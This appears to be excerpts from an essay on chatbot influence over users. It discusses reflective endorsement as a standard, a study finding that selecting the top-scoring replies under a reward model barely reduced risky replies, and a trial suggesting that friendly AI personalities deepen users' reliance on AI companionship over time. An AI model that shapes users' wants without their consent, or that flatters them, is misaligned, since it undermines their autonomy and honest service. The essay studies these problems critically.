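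Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to a standard of reflective approval. It allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but not a programming lesson. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Endorsement on reflection differs from both the earlier standard and the later one. It resembles the diamond case, in which Fred would ask for the other box if he knew what was in it. But people reflect with the beliefs and values they have at the time, so the answer may depend on whether we imagine the user reflecting before or after the chatbot influenced her. If she reflects beforehand with accurate information, the test protects her from a chatbot that first wins her over and then asks whether she approves.

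Written rules also have to affect what training rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite the three risks. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often replies were risky. That is better than one would expect from raw thumbs-up ratings, but this part of the training still did little to discourage the behavior.

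OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several personalities, so Ada could avoid the warmth that Cleo enjoys. The choice is good evidence of what each of them wants now. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that someone who picks a friendly personality may want more AI companionship a month later, and she hasn't consented to that change if nobody told her about it.
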